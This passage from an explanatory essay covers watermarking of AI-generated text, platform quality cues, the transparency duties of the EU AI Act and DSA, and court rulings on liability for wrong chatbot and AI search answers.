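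Plain text can't carry such a record, so companies have to hide a watermark in the choice of words. In one method, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary in half before it picks each token (a word or part of a word), and the model leans towards one half. A detector counts the tokens from the favoured half. In human writing, about 50 percent come from it by chance. If the model picks from it 65 percent of the time, the results are:

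| Length of text | Favoured tokens, human text | Favoured tokens, marked text | Human texts that score as high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 25 | 32 or 33 | About 1 in 60 |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 130 | About 1 in 90,000 |

Short texts are hard to mark as AI-generated, and the EU's voluntary code of practice exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens (PPC Land, 2026). Rewriting a marked text also weakens the mark, so a text may be AI-generated even if a detector finds nothing. Companies that sign the code agree to include both a signed record and a watermark in most images, audio and video, and to offer detectors, normally free of charge.

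A watermark is little help to the woman, who already knows that an AI system wrote the paragraph above her search results. The mark is the same whether the paragraph is right or wrong. Visible labels may even mislead people. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate, whether they were true or false. The EU tested its new label icons on users, but PPC Land mentions only tests of how noticeable and clear they were.

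### Cues to quality and to why something appeared

In 2020, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues proposed that platforms show people better cues instead of removing content. Next to an article, a platform could list the sources it cites, when it first appeared and how many people have seen it. A post with 4,287 likes looks popular, so the platform could also show that 1.5 million people read it, which means less than 0.3 percent of them liked it.

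They also wanted feeds to show why each item had been selected. In their mock-up, a news article gets 19 points: eight for being recent, seven for its references, two for likes and two for friends' interest. Users could change these weights, so someone who cared more about references than about friends' interest could move the article up the feed.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues acknowledged that many of these ideas had not been tested in the settings where platforms might use them. No large platform seems to have adopted the whole design, though some have tried parts of it. In 2020, Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before they shared it, and said that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40 percent more often. TikTok put a banner on videos that its fact-checkers could not verify, and reported in 2021 that sharing fell by 24 percent. Both figures come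 from the companies, and neither measures whether people judged the content better. Facebook and Google have added panels that explain why a post or search result appeared, but neither company appears to have published a test of how the panels affect users' judgement.

A platform can also make a reliable cue misleading. A blue tick on Twitter, now X, meant that staff had confirmed who was behind an account until the company began selling it to subscribers. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, partly because the tick misled users. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues had warned that cues must be hard to game. References are easier to fake than most cues, since a supplement seller can add 20 to a page in an afternoon.

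### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act includes a duty on AI literacy and several on transparency. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Under the new text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty does not extend to members of the public who use these systems, such as patients who ask a hospital's chatbot questions.

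Article 50 sets out the transparency duties:

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose AI systems deal directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
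| Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The July amendment added the later date for marking older systems, and that date has now passed, so all four duties apply. Breaking them can cost a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have begun to respond. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text written by its Claude models.

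None of these duties requires an answer to be correct. The labelling exemption for reviewed text comes closest, because the Commission's guidelines require the reviewer to at least check the facts, but a newspaper can skip the check and use the label instead. The rules also do not limit the amount of information, which the "Clean Information Acts" that Hołyst and colleagues want might do.

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors their recommender systems use to choose what appears in a feed. The law firm Freshfields notes that this rule doesn't apply to search engines, and that platforms need not reveal how much weight each factor carries. The explanation therefore falls well short of what Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues proposed, and it appears in a document that few people read. Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps users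 judge what they see.

Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In practice this is often a chronological feed. An American experiment suggests that such feeds don't make people better informed. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, and reported in 2023 that these users saw more posts from untrustworthy sources and knew no more about politics than those who kept the usual feed. But the option at least gives people some control, if they can find it. In March 2026, the campaign group EDRi (2026) filed a complaint alleging that YouTube makes its version hard to reach.

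It is unclear how Article 38 applies to chatbots. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* points out that somebody will have to decide when a chatbot such as ChatGPT contains a recommender system. If tailoring answers to a user's earlier conversations counts, OpenAI might have to offer a version without that tailoring.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

If a company has to pay for the harm its wrong answers cause, it has a reason to prevent errors that users would otherwise have to catch. Courts have started to decide, in a few cases, when companies must pay for this harm.

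On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued a preliminary injunction ordering Google to stop repeating false claims that AI Overviews had made about two publishing companies. PPC Land describes this as the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for defamation in its summaries. A search engine that only passes on other people's content is normally protected until somebody tells it about a clear violation. UTS (2026) explains that the court refused Google this protection because an Overview evaluates its sources and rewords the results, which makes it Google's own statement.

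Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected this argument because the Overview made sense by itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The court's view fits how people behave, since few open the links. The ruling isn't final, and Google said it would appeal.

Unlike the publishers, who were the subjects of false claims, the woman would be a reader who acted on one. Her position is closer to that of Jake Moffatt in a small Canadian case from 2024. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal found that he had no reason to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him about C$800.

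Neither case settles who would pay if the woman followed a general search engine's bad advice about ibuprofen and damaged her kidneys. She had no contract like Moffatt's, and she would have to prove that the answer caused the harm. Heavier liability could lead companies to stop answering medical questions, including the ones their systems get right. Nobody has measured whether rulings like these make machine answers more accurate.
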